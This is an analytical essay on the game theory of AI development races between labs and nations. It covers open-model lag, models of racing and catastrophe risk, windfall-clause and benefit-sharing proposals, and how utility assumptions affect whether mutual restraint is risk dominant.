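The speed at which followers match the leaders is one piece of evidence about θ. The research group Epoch AI compares the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the open models have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch's index of general ability, a gap about the same size as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

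The lag is longer in higher-stakes areas such as cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a rival model.

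Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, warn that the true gap is probably larger, since leading companies don't always release their best models. Their comparison of open and closed models also only partly matches the contest between China and the United States.

If progress is steady, a lag of a few months suggests a low θ, because a follower soon has nearly everything the leader had. But the same lag matters more when the frontier moves faster. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an 18-month "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Progress speeds up so much that the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so a follower four months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader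 finished. Today's short lag is therefore weak evidence about θ in the part of the race when most of the abundance would appear.

Catching up also takes longer than the lag suggests. In a companion paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A leader that restrains alone therefore has a year before it loses its place. If two countries start level, a secret advance by one is decisive only once it opens a long enough lead, and the agreement holds if the other can respond before then.

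### What the contest adds to the speed

Gan's main paper measures how much of a race comes from the contest for a commercial prize and how much comes from each racer bearing only part of the danger it creates. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, every lab keeps the value of its business, and one also wins the prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, and a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

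Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the minimum reduction in danger that would make one more month of delay worthwhile. It is measured in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the catastrophe rate added up over time. Under a rule that binds all three labs, the hurdle is 0.25 points, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A lab that chooses for itself counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the hurdle to 0.75. The contest between the labs adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3.

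| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If winning no longer depends on speed, the gap in the chance of catastrophe between the race and the common rule shrinks by 63 of its 69 percentage points. The contest accounts for less of the gap if each lab first counts all the danger from its own research. That change lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The average is 44 percent if full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

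Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research, so part of the result follows from assuming a fast race. The model is better evidence about what changes the speed of the race than about how fast labs would go.

Greater abundance by itself doesn't change what labs choose in this model. A lab's payoff is its chance of survival, times a discount for delay, times the sum of its business and its expected prize. If the businesses and the prize all double in value, the payoff doubles at every speed, so each lab's best choice stays the same. The share of the industry's total value that is in the prize does matter. Gan varies this contested share while keeping the labs as sensitive to a head start as before. The hurdles and the winner's shares in the table follow from his formulas.

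| Contested share of industry value | Winner's share of industry value | Hurdle, in points a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 83% | 12.0 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe stays at about 6 percent in all three rows. So labs race faster if AI makes the industry richer by enlarging the prize, and slow down if it makes every surviving business more valuable without changing the prize. For example, doubling the value of the businesses in the middle row would cut the contested share to a third and the hurdle to 5.8.

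The contest disappears if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then work from a single frontier, so one lab's research brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however hard it works. The other cause of racing also disappears, because a lab's research now changes the hazard and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the two as it would under a common rule, and its hurdle falls to 0.25. In the two-sided share model, this is the case where θ is one half.

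Gan notes that real releases fall short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start for the length of the delay, and private research brings back the incentive to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. This omission is important because American companies cite fear of a foreign rival as a main reason for not slowing down.

Measures that leave the race itself unchanged reduce risk much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan tests the effect of such audits raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. If a single lab slows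 to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the benefit of binding every lab to the rule.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Outside AI, there is direct evidence that who can capture new wealth matters more than how much there is. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied how violence in Colombia's civil war responded to the world prices of its two largest exports, coffee and oil. These prices change for reasons that have little to do with fighting in any particular town, so they could compare municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with those that grew less, and the oil region with the rest of the country, as prices changed.

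When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue increased, and so did violence in the oil region. Higher coffee prices therefore reduced violence, while higher oil prices increased it. According to Conexión INTAL (2015), a publication of the Inter-American Development Bank, sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the coffee pattern, while coal and gold followed the oil pattern.

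Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to where the money goes. Coffee income reaches many people as wages, which gives them more to lose by joining an armed group. Oil income arrives as revenue that an armed group can try to seize. In terms of the race, higher coffee prices mainly raise R − T, while higher oil prices raise T and the lone restrainer's loss. These findings are stronger evidence than the comparisons between rich and poor countries, in which the two effects may cancel out.

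AI abundance would work like coffee if it came mostly as cheaper goods, better medicine and higher incomes in many countries, and like oil if it came mostly as profits and military power for whoever owned the best models and data centers. The comparison is limited because Colombia's armed groups were fighting over existing revenue inside one country, and neither side could cause a disaster that ruined both. But it supports the share model's conclusion that a richer prize can move behavior in either direction.

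### Promising a share in advance

If a low θ makes abundance useful, the two sides could try to set it beforehand by agreeing that the winner will share. The best-known version for companies is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under it, AI developers would promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm trades safety against speed, and the winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. A number e measures how much a firm minds losing. If e is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, and if e is 1, as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum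 of 1, so the leader tends to give up more safety for speed when firms mind losing more.

A pledge to donate part of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the lead is 0.25 and e is 0.5, so that the race is 50 percent safe. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.5 and its rival's is 0.25. If both firms promise to donate half of the prize to causes that each values at 60 percent as much as its own profits, a safe race is worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser. The gap shrinks from half of the winner's payoff to less than a third of it, and safety rises to 80 percent under the model's formula. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the loser's rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

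Bova and colleagues find that such pledges are often worthwhile. With two firms and moderate danger, firms gain even by pledging the entire windfall, if they value the donations at 60 percent or more of the profits. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more safety to gain. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, which protects a firm that signs from a rival that keeps everything.

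In the share model of two countries, with a 20 percent catastrophe risk, a lone racer that would otherwise take 90 percent of the abundance would have to promise its rival 34 percent of the total, three eighths of its winnings, to bring its own share, θ, down to 0.56. That is far more than any country has ever given a defeated competitor as a matter of policy, though the racer would also be giving from a far larger total.

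More recent proposals are more modest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing AI resources and technology mainly as a way to draw non-frontier countries into a safety treaty. This may add signatories, but it doesn't change what the two leading racers can expect from each other unless they are among the recipients. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the ways to reduce racing between nations. It covers only "soft" commitments to share, on the grounds that hard ones are probably technically infeasible.

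### Whether the winner would pay

A soft commitment to share abundance helps only to the extent that the other side believes it. Suppose a lone racer would end up with half of the abundance if it kept its promise and 90 percent if it broke it. If both sides think the promise will hold with probability k, the expected value of θ is 0.9 − 0.4k. At a 20 percent catastrophe risk, θ must fall to the threshold of 0.5625, which requires k to reach about 84 percent. A government also knows more about its own intentions than about its rival's. If it plans to break its promise, its T does not fall, and it will race however much it trusts the other side.

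The model of Bova and colleagues offers only limited reassurance on this point. They show that a firm that learns mid-race how capable everyone is rarely wants to leave the clause, but at that stage the clause still improves safety. After a safe victory it has no further safety benefit, and the winner in the example would have 1 by keeping everything and 0.8 by paying. They acknowledge that a winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

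Governments have the same problem, with no court to enforce their promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. First, AI would shift the balance of power, so a country's good behavior while others can push back is weak evidence of how it would behave when they can't. Second, intentions change. A new president can abandon a promise, and the prospect of dominance may change the minds of the leaders who made it.

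A standard remedy is for a country to set up a penalty for breaking its own promise, for example by publicly staking its reputation on keeping it. Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would be large enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other countries can punish a cheater by refusing to cooperate later, but only if they still have something to withhold.

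Abundance weakens a fixed penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest note that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. In the example, the gain from breaking the promise is 0.4 × Y. A penalty of 50 exceeds the gain of 40 when Y is 100, but is only an eighth of the gain of 400 when Y is 1,000. The fixed cost of racing failed in the same way.

They see more hope in measures that make the promise difficult or impossible to break, although several of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also think imperfect credibility might be enough. A rival that isn't sure a decisive advantage is possible, or that expects to catch up in a few years, needs less reassurance, and for a shorter time. That is enough for their purpose of discouraging a preventive war. It is less clear that it would persuade a rival to stop racing, since stopping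 would expose it to the advantage it fears.

### Paying in technology along the way

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries during the race and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research in exchange. This doesn't rely on a promise about the end of the race. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agree not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build a bomb, and nine have. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint, and critics worry that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

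Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. The laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. In the model, the bargain can survive even when neither side can fully observe whether the other is complying.

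When being first is worth a great deal, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too close has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is too far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share.

The bargain addresses both parts of the abundance problem, since it leaves a lone restrainer with more and keeps it able to respond. But the prize for coming first still weakens the bargain, as would a sudden acceleration. While progress is steady, a laggard six months behind can credibly threaten to respond. In the last months of a takeoff like Gan's, the same six months could put it too far behind for that threat to matter. The leader would then have to share technology faster just when it had the most reason to stop sharing.

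## How much extra wealth is worth to those who already have plenty

The strict limits on a lone racer's share, such as 56 percent at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, come from assuming that value is proportional to wealth. On that assumption, a side already a thousand times richer than today values the next 800 units as much as the first 800. Few people think about money that way, and the limits are looser if extra wealth matters less to a side that already has plenty.

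### Logarithmic value

Suppose each side has a wealth of 1 today, so that Y = 2, and values wealth by its natural logarithm, as Drexler does. A catastrophe is as bad for each side as falling to a hundredth of today's wealth, which is worth ln 0.01 = −4.6. The rest of the share model stays the same, and the payoffs become

R = ln(Y/2)

T = (1 − r) ln(θY) + r ln 0.01

P = (1 − r) × [ln(θY) + ln((1 − θ)Y)] / 2 + r ln 0.01

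S = (1 − r) ln((1 − θ)Y) + r ln 0.01

Y cancels out of the lone restrainer's loss, which depends only on how unequal the shares are:

P − S = (1 − r) × ln(θ / (1 − θ)) / 2

With θ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, this is 0.8 × ln 9 / 2 = 0.88, whether the two sides are rich or poor. The loss from breaking restraint, R − T, is 0.45 today, so q* = 0.88 / (0.45 + 0.88) = 0.66. If Y grows a thousandfold, R rises by ln 1,000 = 6.91, but T rises by only 80 percent of that, because there is a one-in-five chance that nothing is left to enjoy. The loss from breaking restraint therefore rises by 1.38, to 1.83, and q* falls to 0.88 / 2.71 = 0.32. When value was proportional to wealth, the same share and risk produced a prisoner's dilemma once abundance was large.

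Abundance can make restraint risk dominant even if a lone racer takes nine tenths of it. The growth required depends heavily on the risk.

| Catastrophe risk (r) | q* today | q* after a thousandfold rise in Y | Rise in Y at which restraint becomes risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.98 | about 820 billion-fold |
| 10% | none (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.61 | about 39,000-fold |
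| 20% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 8.5-fold |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.20 | already risk dominant |

At a 10 percent risk, a thousandfold rise in shared abundance turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but racing is still the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back. This is because logarithmic utility grows slowly, and a low risk multiplies that growth by a small number.

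How bad a catastrophe is assumed to be matters as much as how much wealth there is to gain. In this model, treating a catastrophe as equivalent to being left with a ten-thousandth of today's wealth, instead of a hundredth, has the same effect on q* as making both sides a hundred times richer. Under that harsher assumption and a 10 percent risk, restraint would become risk dominant after a 390-fold rise in both sides' wealth. Restraint will take far more abundance to become risk dominant for a leader who thinks of a catastrophe as a bad recession than for one who thinks of it as everyone dying.

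### When the loser gets none of the new wealth

In this version, a side that restrains alone still gets 10 percent of Y, so a thousandfold rise in Y makes it 200 times richer than it is today. The example of North Korea suggests that this assumption is generous.

Suppose instead that a side that loses the race stays at today's wealth of 1, which has a value of zero, and the winner takes the other Y − 1. Then

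P − S = (1 − r) ln(Y − 1) / 2

R − T = ln(Y/2) − (1 − r) ln(Y − 1) − r ln 0.01

Now the lone restrainer's loss grows with Y too. The table keeps r at 0.2.

| Rise in Y | q* if the loser gets 10 percent of Y | q* if the loser stays at today's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10-fold | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 100-fold | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.32 | 0.63 |

With no growth, there is nothing extra to win, so a side can restrain without trusting its rival at all. Racing becomes risk dominant once Y has grown about 3.7-fold. As Y grows further, the trust required, q*, approaches (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 0.67 here. That limit is below one half only if r exceeds one third, so in this version restraint stays risk dominant under very large abundance only if racing is extremely dangerous.

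A small share for the loser is enough to reverse this. With a thousandfold rise in wealth and a 20 percent risk, restraint is risk dominant if a lone restrainer ends up about 25 times as rich as today, which is little more than 1 percent of the total. That is far less than the near-equal split needed when value is proportional to wealth, so modest promises of benefit sharing look more useful. But the amount the loser gets has to grow with the total. A fixed payment, however large it seems today, eventually leaves the loser in the right-hand column.

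### Value with an upper limit

Economists often use utility functions in which wealth loses its value even faster. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes the rate of decline with a number called γ. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, the logarithmic case, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. If γ is above 1, utility stays below a fixed limit however much a person consumes.

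Jones sets the ceiling using the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption. If death is worth 0 and γ is 2, the value of consuming c times today's amount is 7 − 1/c. Life at today's consumption is therefore worth 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

Jones's paper does not model a rival, but his function can replace the logarithm in the share model, with a catastrophe valued at 0. If the loser gets 10 percent of Y and the risk is 20 percent, q* is 0.68 today. It falls to 0.12 after a tenfold rise in Y and to about 0.001 after a thousandfold rise, because both sides are then so close to the ceiling that winning hardly matters. At a risk of only 5 percent, a tenfold rise lowers q* to 0.41, whereas with logarithmic value it took an 820 billion-fold rise to get q* below one half.

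If the loser keeps today's wealth, q* stays above zero even when Y is very large. R is then 7 and T is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so a side loses 1.4 by breaking restraint. A side that restrains alone against a racer gives up an even chance of moving from 6 to 7, and so loses 0.8 × 1 / 2 = 0.4. Therefore q* = 0.4 / 1.8 = 0.22. If the winner left the loser with nothing, and that were as bad as the catastrophe, the lone restrainer would lose 0.8 × 7 / 2 = 2.8 and q* would be 0.67, the same as the logarithmic limit.

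The next table compares the limits of q* as Y grows. The bounded row uses Jones's function with γ = 2.

| Value of wealth | Loser gets a fixed share, 1 − θ | Loser stays at today's wealth | Risk above which restraint is risk dominant if the loser stays at today's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (1 − r)(2θ − 1)/r, a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.2 and θ = 0.9 | (1 − r)/r, a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.2 | 67% |
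| Logarithmic | 0 | (1 − r)/(1 + r), or 0.67 at r = 0.2 | 33% |
| Bounded | 0 | (1 − r)/(1 + 13r), or 0.22 at r = 0.2 | 6.7% |

The zeros in the table hold for any risk above zero, but when the risk is low, the zero for logarithmic utility is approached only at levels of abundance too high to matter in practice.

### How much risk a planner would accept for growth

Jones asks when a society should stop using AI that makes it richer but might end it. In his simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction in each year of use. A planner who cares about everyone equally keeps using it until the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption, its current level, to ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

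With logarithmic value, the planner stops AI after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. The chance of extinction along the way is one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk is five, and the planner never starts, whatever γ is.

| γ | Total extinction risk accepted for 10 percent growth | Largest one-time risk accepted for infinite consumption | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
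|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 2.6% | 27% |

(The last two columns of the first row use γ = 1.01.) Jones finds logarithmic utility (γ = 1) unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. He notes that a large literature in economics focuses on values above 1. This favors the bounded row of the limits table, the most hopeful one for restraint. However, the value of a year of life determines how much people would lose by dying today but provides little evidence about γ. The three rows differ most at a thousand times today's average consumption, a level at which nobody has ever lived.

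Jones's planner compares AI with no AI, so the results bear most directly on a permanent pause. If both sides pause for good, R stays at 6 in the bounded case. A lone racer can get at most 7, and only if it survives, so it does worse than under a joint pause whenever the risk is above one seventh, or about 14 percent, no matter how large the prize is. With Jones's logarithmic version, a racer that became 1,800 times richer would still come out ahead at any risk below 56 percent. Bounded value therefore keeps a permanent pause better than racing alone as the prize grows, provided the risk is above one seventh. Restraint is still the better choice only if each side thinks the other is likely enough to hold back. At a 20 percent risk, if the loser stays at today's wealth, that probability must exceed 0.5 under a permanent pause, compared with 0.22 under joint development at a safe pace.

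Longer lives are the exception to Jones's caution, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. The planner with γ = 2 therefore accepts a much larger risk when AI also cuts mortality. In a race, the effect depends on who gets the medicine. In Jones's example, a society that doesn't discount the future counts a doubled lifespan as twice as good. If that doubled the value of winning from 7 to 14 and the loser stayed at 6, the lone restrainer's loss would rise from 0.4 to 3.2 and the loss from breaking restraint from 1.4 to 2.8. The threshold would rise from 0.22 to 3.2 / (3.2 + 2.8) = 0.53. If the loser got the medicine as well, the loser's value would also double and the threshold would stay at 0.22. A promise to share medical advances might therefore do more for restraint than a promise to share money, and the winner would probably give up less to keep it.

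### Racers who stop once they are rich

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft, replaces Jones's single planner with two racing teams. Each team chooses how much AI to use, and more use makes the world richer and extinction more likely. The team with the greater sum of starting advantage and AI use wins, and the loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. Currie finds that the follower eventually stops trying to overtake the leader, and that faster growth makes the race safer.

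A numerical example illustrates his reasoning. Suppose the loser gets 70 percent of what the winner gets, and overtaking the leader would add a 1.8 percent chance of extinction. If value is logarithmic in wealth, getting 70 percent instead of 100 percent lowers the follower's value by ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, however rich the two teams are. The extra risk reduces it by 1.8 percent of the value of being alive, which grows with wealth. The follower therefore gives up once being alive is worth about 0.36 / 0.018 = 20. Today it is worth 6, as in Jones's paper.

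The racers stop when the value of life reaches 20. It starts at 6, so consumption must first grow by a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. At Currie's rates of growth and risk, which are the same as Jones's, the chance of surviving that long is about 25 percent. A planner would stop after 55-fold growth, with a 67 percent chance of survival. Doubling the growth rate gets the racers to the same wealth in half the time and raises their chance of survival to about 50 percent. This benefit of abundance is different from a lower belief threshold, because the teams in Currie's model know each other's capabilities and don't have to guess what the other will do.

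The result also depends on the loser getting 70 percent. If the loser gets only 10 percent, as in the share model, the follower gives up when life is worth about 129, and the chance of surviving until then is less than one in 200,000. If the loser stays at today's consumption, there is no such point. The gap between winning and losing then grows with the winner's wealth, so a follower who would race when the leader was 12 percent richer than today would be keener to race at every higher level. In both Currie's model and the share model, growth helps only if it also reaches the loser.

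For the loser's share, Currie cites Japan, whose income per person had reached about 77 percent of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat. But Japan was by then an American ally, and it built much of that income itself. A country that had fallen behind in AI might find it harder to catch up on its own.

In one extension of Currie's model, the follower starts with a lower income and races harder because it has less to lose. Jones similarly expects people in poor countries to accept gambles that the rich would refuse. If so, the poorer of two rivals would need more trust than the richer one to choose restraint, and the thresholds in the tables, which assume equal starting wealth, would be too low for it.

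Currie doubts that the wealth effect would decide a real race, and expects rising danger to be a stronger deterrent. He writes that it is "hard to imagine China being persuaded" by an American promise that there will be enough growth for everyone. He does think a richer shared future should make both teams less inclined to race if they can trust the winner not to enslave or destroy the loser.

### Value that depends on being ahead

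Logarithmic and bounded value both assume that a side cares about its own wealth and not about its rival's. If a side cares only about being ahead, the value of an outcome is its own share of the total minus its rival's. An equal split is then worth 0, and a lone racer's lead is worth 2θ − 1, or 0.8 if θ is 0.9. Neither value depends on the total, Y, so the thousandfold expansion changes nothing. If the side instead measured its lead in units of wealth, the expansion would make matters worse, because a lone racer's lead would grow with Y.

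A purely competitive side would not even fear a catastrophe that ruined both equally, since it would still be level with its rival. It would race at any risk short of certain disaster. If it also gave a catastrophe a cost K of its own, the threshold would be

q* = (1 − r)(2θ − 1) / (rK)

For r = 0.2, θ = 0.9 and K = 5, that is 0.64 / 1 = 0.64, whether Y is 2 or 2,000.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. *Is More Always Better?*, a 1998 survey by the public health researchers Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, popularized a test in which people choose between two imaginary worlds, one where they have more than others and one where they have more in absolute terms but less than others. In one such survey, quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, 33 percent of respondents preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned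 $200,000. When every amount was four times as large, 48 percent chose the world in which they were ahead. If that difference is real, people care more about their rank as they get richer, whereas the abundance argument depends on them caring less.

Later surveys find the same kind of preference. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and €4,000 while others earned €6,000. About 33 percent gave up the extra €1,000 to be ahead. People who often compare themselves with others were more likely to do so, as were people satisfied with their income, although the link with satisfaction was statistically significant only after controlling for several other attitudes. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that most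 people care about both relative and absolute amounts, even for goods like vacations and cars, where earlier work had suggested that only one mattered.

The surveys on relative income ask hypothetical questions. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Even taken at face value, the surveys find that about a third to a half of people put rank first when asked about income, which doesn't support assigning a purely competitive utility function to a whole population.

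Even a mixed function can greatly raise the abundance needed for restraint to become risk dominant. Suppose each side values the logarithm of its own wealth minus half the logarithm of its rival's, and a catastrophe is as bad as before. With θ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the game today is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas it would be a stag hunt if neither side minded the other's wealth. After a thousandfold rise in Y, q* is 0.73 instead of 0.32. Restraint becomes risk dominant only after Y rises 3.7 million-fold, instead of 8.5-fold.

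The kind of wealth also seems to matter. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2005 study by Solnick and Hemenway, in which health and safety were among the things people cared least about having more of than others. People were more competitive about public goods than about private ones. Cures for diseases would therefore be the part of the abundance least likely to set off competition over rank, while national prestige might be one of the most likely.

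### Whether states care about being ahead

This preference also appears in how people view other nations. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) described trade policies to 2,350 Americans and varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. Some respondents, mainly those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the partner over one that helped both.

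Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how governments behave, and public opinion doesn't settle the question. Liberals assume that states pursue absolute gains and so have good prospects for cooperation. Realists assume that states worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more now may be a stronger enemy later. Snidal (1991) finds in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two actors, as in the share model.

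Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that both camps were wrong to explain states' behavior by assuming different preferences. He used a simple game to trace the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, so that the same state could care about its rival's gains in one situation and ignore them in another. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, similarly summarizes Powell's later work as showing that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security, including whether attack is easier than defense.

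In the logarithmic share model, take the case where Y has grown a thousandfold, θ is 0.9, r is 0.2 and q* is 0.32, and neither side minds its rival's wealth. Suppose the winner of a race might use its lead to ruin the loser, with probability k, and the loser would find this as bad as a catastrophe. If k is 24 percent, the expected value of losing falls from 5.30 to 2.91. The lone restrainer's loss rises from 0.88 to 0.4 × (7.50 − 2.91) = 1.83, which equals the loss from breaking restraint, so q* rises to 0.5. If k is 50 percent, q* is 0.61. An observer might conclude that such a state cared about being ahead for its own sake, when it only feared what its rival could do with a lead.

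On this view, a state's attitude to wealth depends on whether a winner could dominate a nuclear power, which is Fearon's question. If it couldn't, k is close to zero and the more hopeful logarithmic and bounded thresholds apply. If it could, a state that cares only about its own survival and prosperity must act as if it were competing for rank. Making the loser safe would then change the state's behavior without changing its values, which is more practical than persuading governments to be less competitive.

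In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), the political scientist Joseph Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored important additional sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He also argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of confronting it. Domestic politics may be one source of this sensitivity that security alone doesn't explain. Using parallel surveys in the United States and China, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) link trade tension to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains, and expect more opposition to cooperation in the declining power than in the rising one. An American president who signed an agreement that made both countries vastly richer could still lose votes if China seemed to be getting the better deal.

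## Whether a threshold below one half is enough to expect restraint

The belief threshold q* is the probability of rival restraint above which a side prefers to hold back, and the two sides' beliefs may be above or below it. If q* is 0.4, a side that gives its rival a 30 percent chance of restraint still races, while two sides that are sure of each other can hold back even if q* is 0.7. Risk dominance picks between the two equilibria of a stag hunt by assuming that each side gives the other even odds of restraint, but governments and companies that have watched each other for years have no obvious reason to hold that belief.

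### How a small doubt spreads

One reason to expect restraint comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which drops the assumption that both sides know the payoffs exactly. Each side makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate and cannot see the other's. Game theorists call this a global game because a player has to consider a whole range of possible games, not just the most likely one. For two players with two choices each, the paper proves that only the risk-dominant choice survives as the errors shrink toward zero.

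Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through a simple case in which two players decide whether to invest. The same steps apply to the base example, where R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. Suppose the sides are unsure how much racing harms whoever races. Let h be that harm, beyond what the base example already counts, so that T = 8 − h and P = 4 − h. A side then loses 2 + h by breaking joint restraint and 4 − h by restraining alone, and

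q* = (4 − h) / 6

If h is above 4, restraint is better whatever the rival does. If h is below −2, racing is much safer or more profitable than the base example assumes, and it is better whatever the rival does. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt. Before making its estimate, each side considers all values of h about equally likely.

A side whose estimate is below −2 races. A side whose estimate is just above −2 would need near certainty that its rival will show restraint. But the rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the rival races. The odds of restraint are therefore only about even, so this side races too. This moves the dividing line up a little, and the same reasoning then applies to a side just above the new line. If the errors have a typical size of 0.1, the line moves from −2 to about −1.75, then to about −1.55, and continues in shrinking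 steps until it stops at h = 1, where q* = 3/6 and even odds are enough.

The same reasoning also works downward from h = 4. A side whose estimate is just below 4 expects at least even odds that the other side will restrain, and it needs almost no chance of that to prefer restraint. So it restrains, and repeating the argument lowers the cutoff for restraint until it also reaches 1. Each side therefore restrains if its estimate is above 1 and races if it is below. In the base example h is 0, so both sides race, even if each knows h to within a hundredth and would prefer joint restraint.

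In this argument, each side knows the payoffs well but isn't certain what the other side knows, or what the other side thinks it knows. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme linked this "grain of doubt" to Thomas Schelling's work on surprise attack, in which each side's fear of being struck first increases the other's.

If the argument holds for AI, each side's behavior changes only when q* crosses one half. Abundance that lowers q* from 0.67 to 0.52 would not change what either side does, but a further fall to 0.48 would.

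### When the argument fails

Van Damme and Carlsson note in their paper on stag hunts that the chain of reasoning can start only if players consider it possible that one choice is best regardless of what the others do. This is easy to imagine for racing, since some people think the danger is negligible, but harder for restraint. In several of the race models, including the LessWrong post's, a side that restrains against a racer always does worse than one that races too, because a catastrophe would harm it either way.

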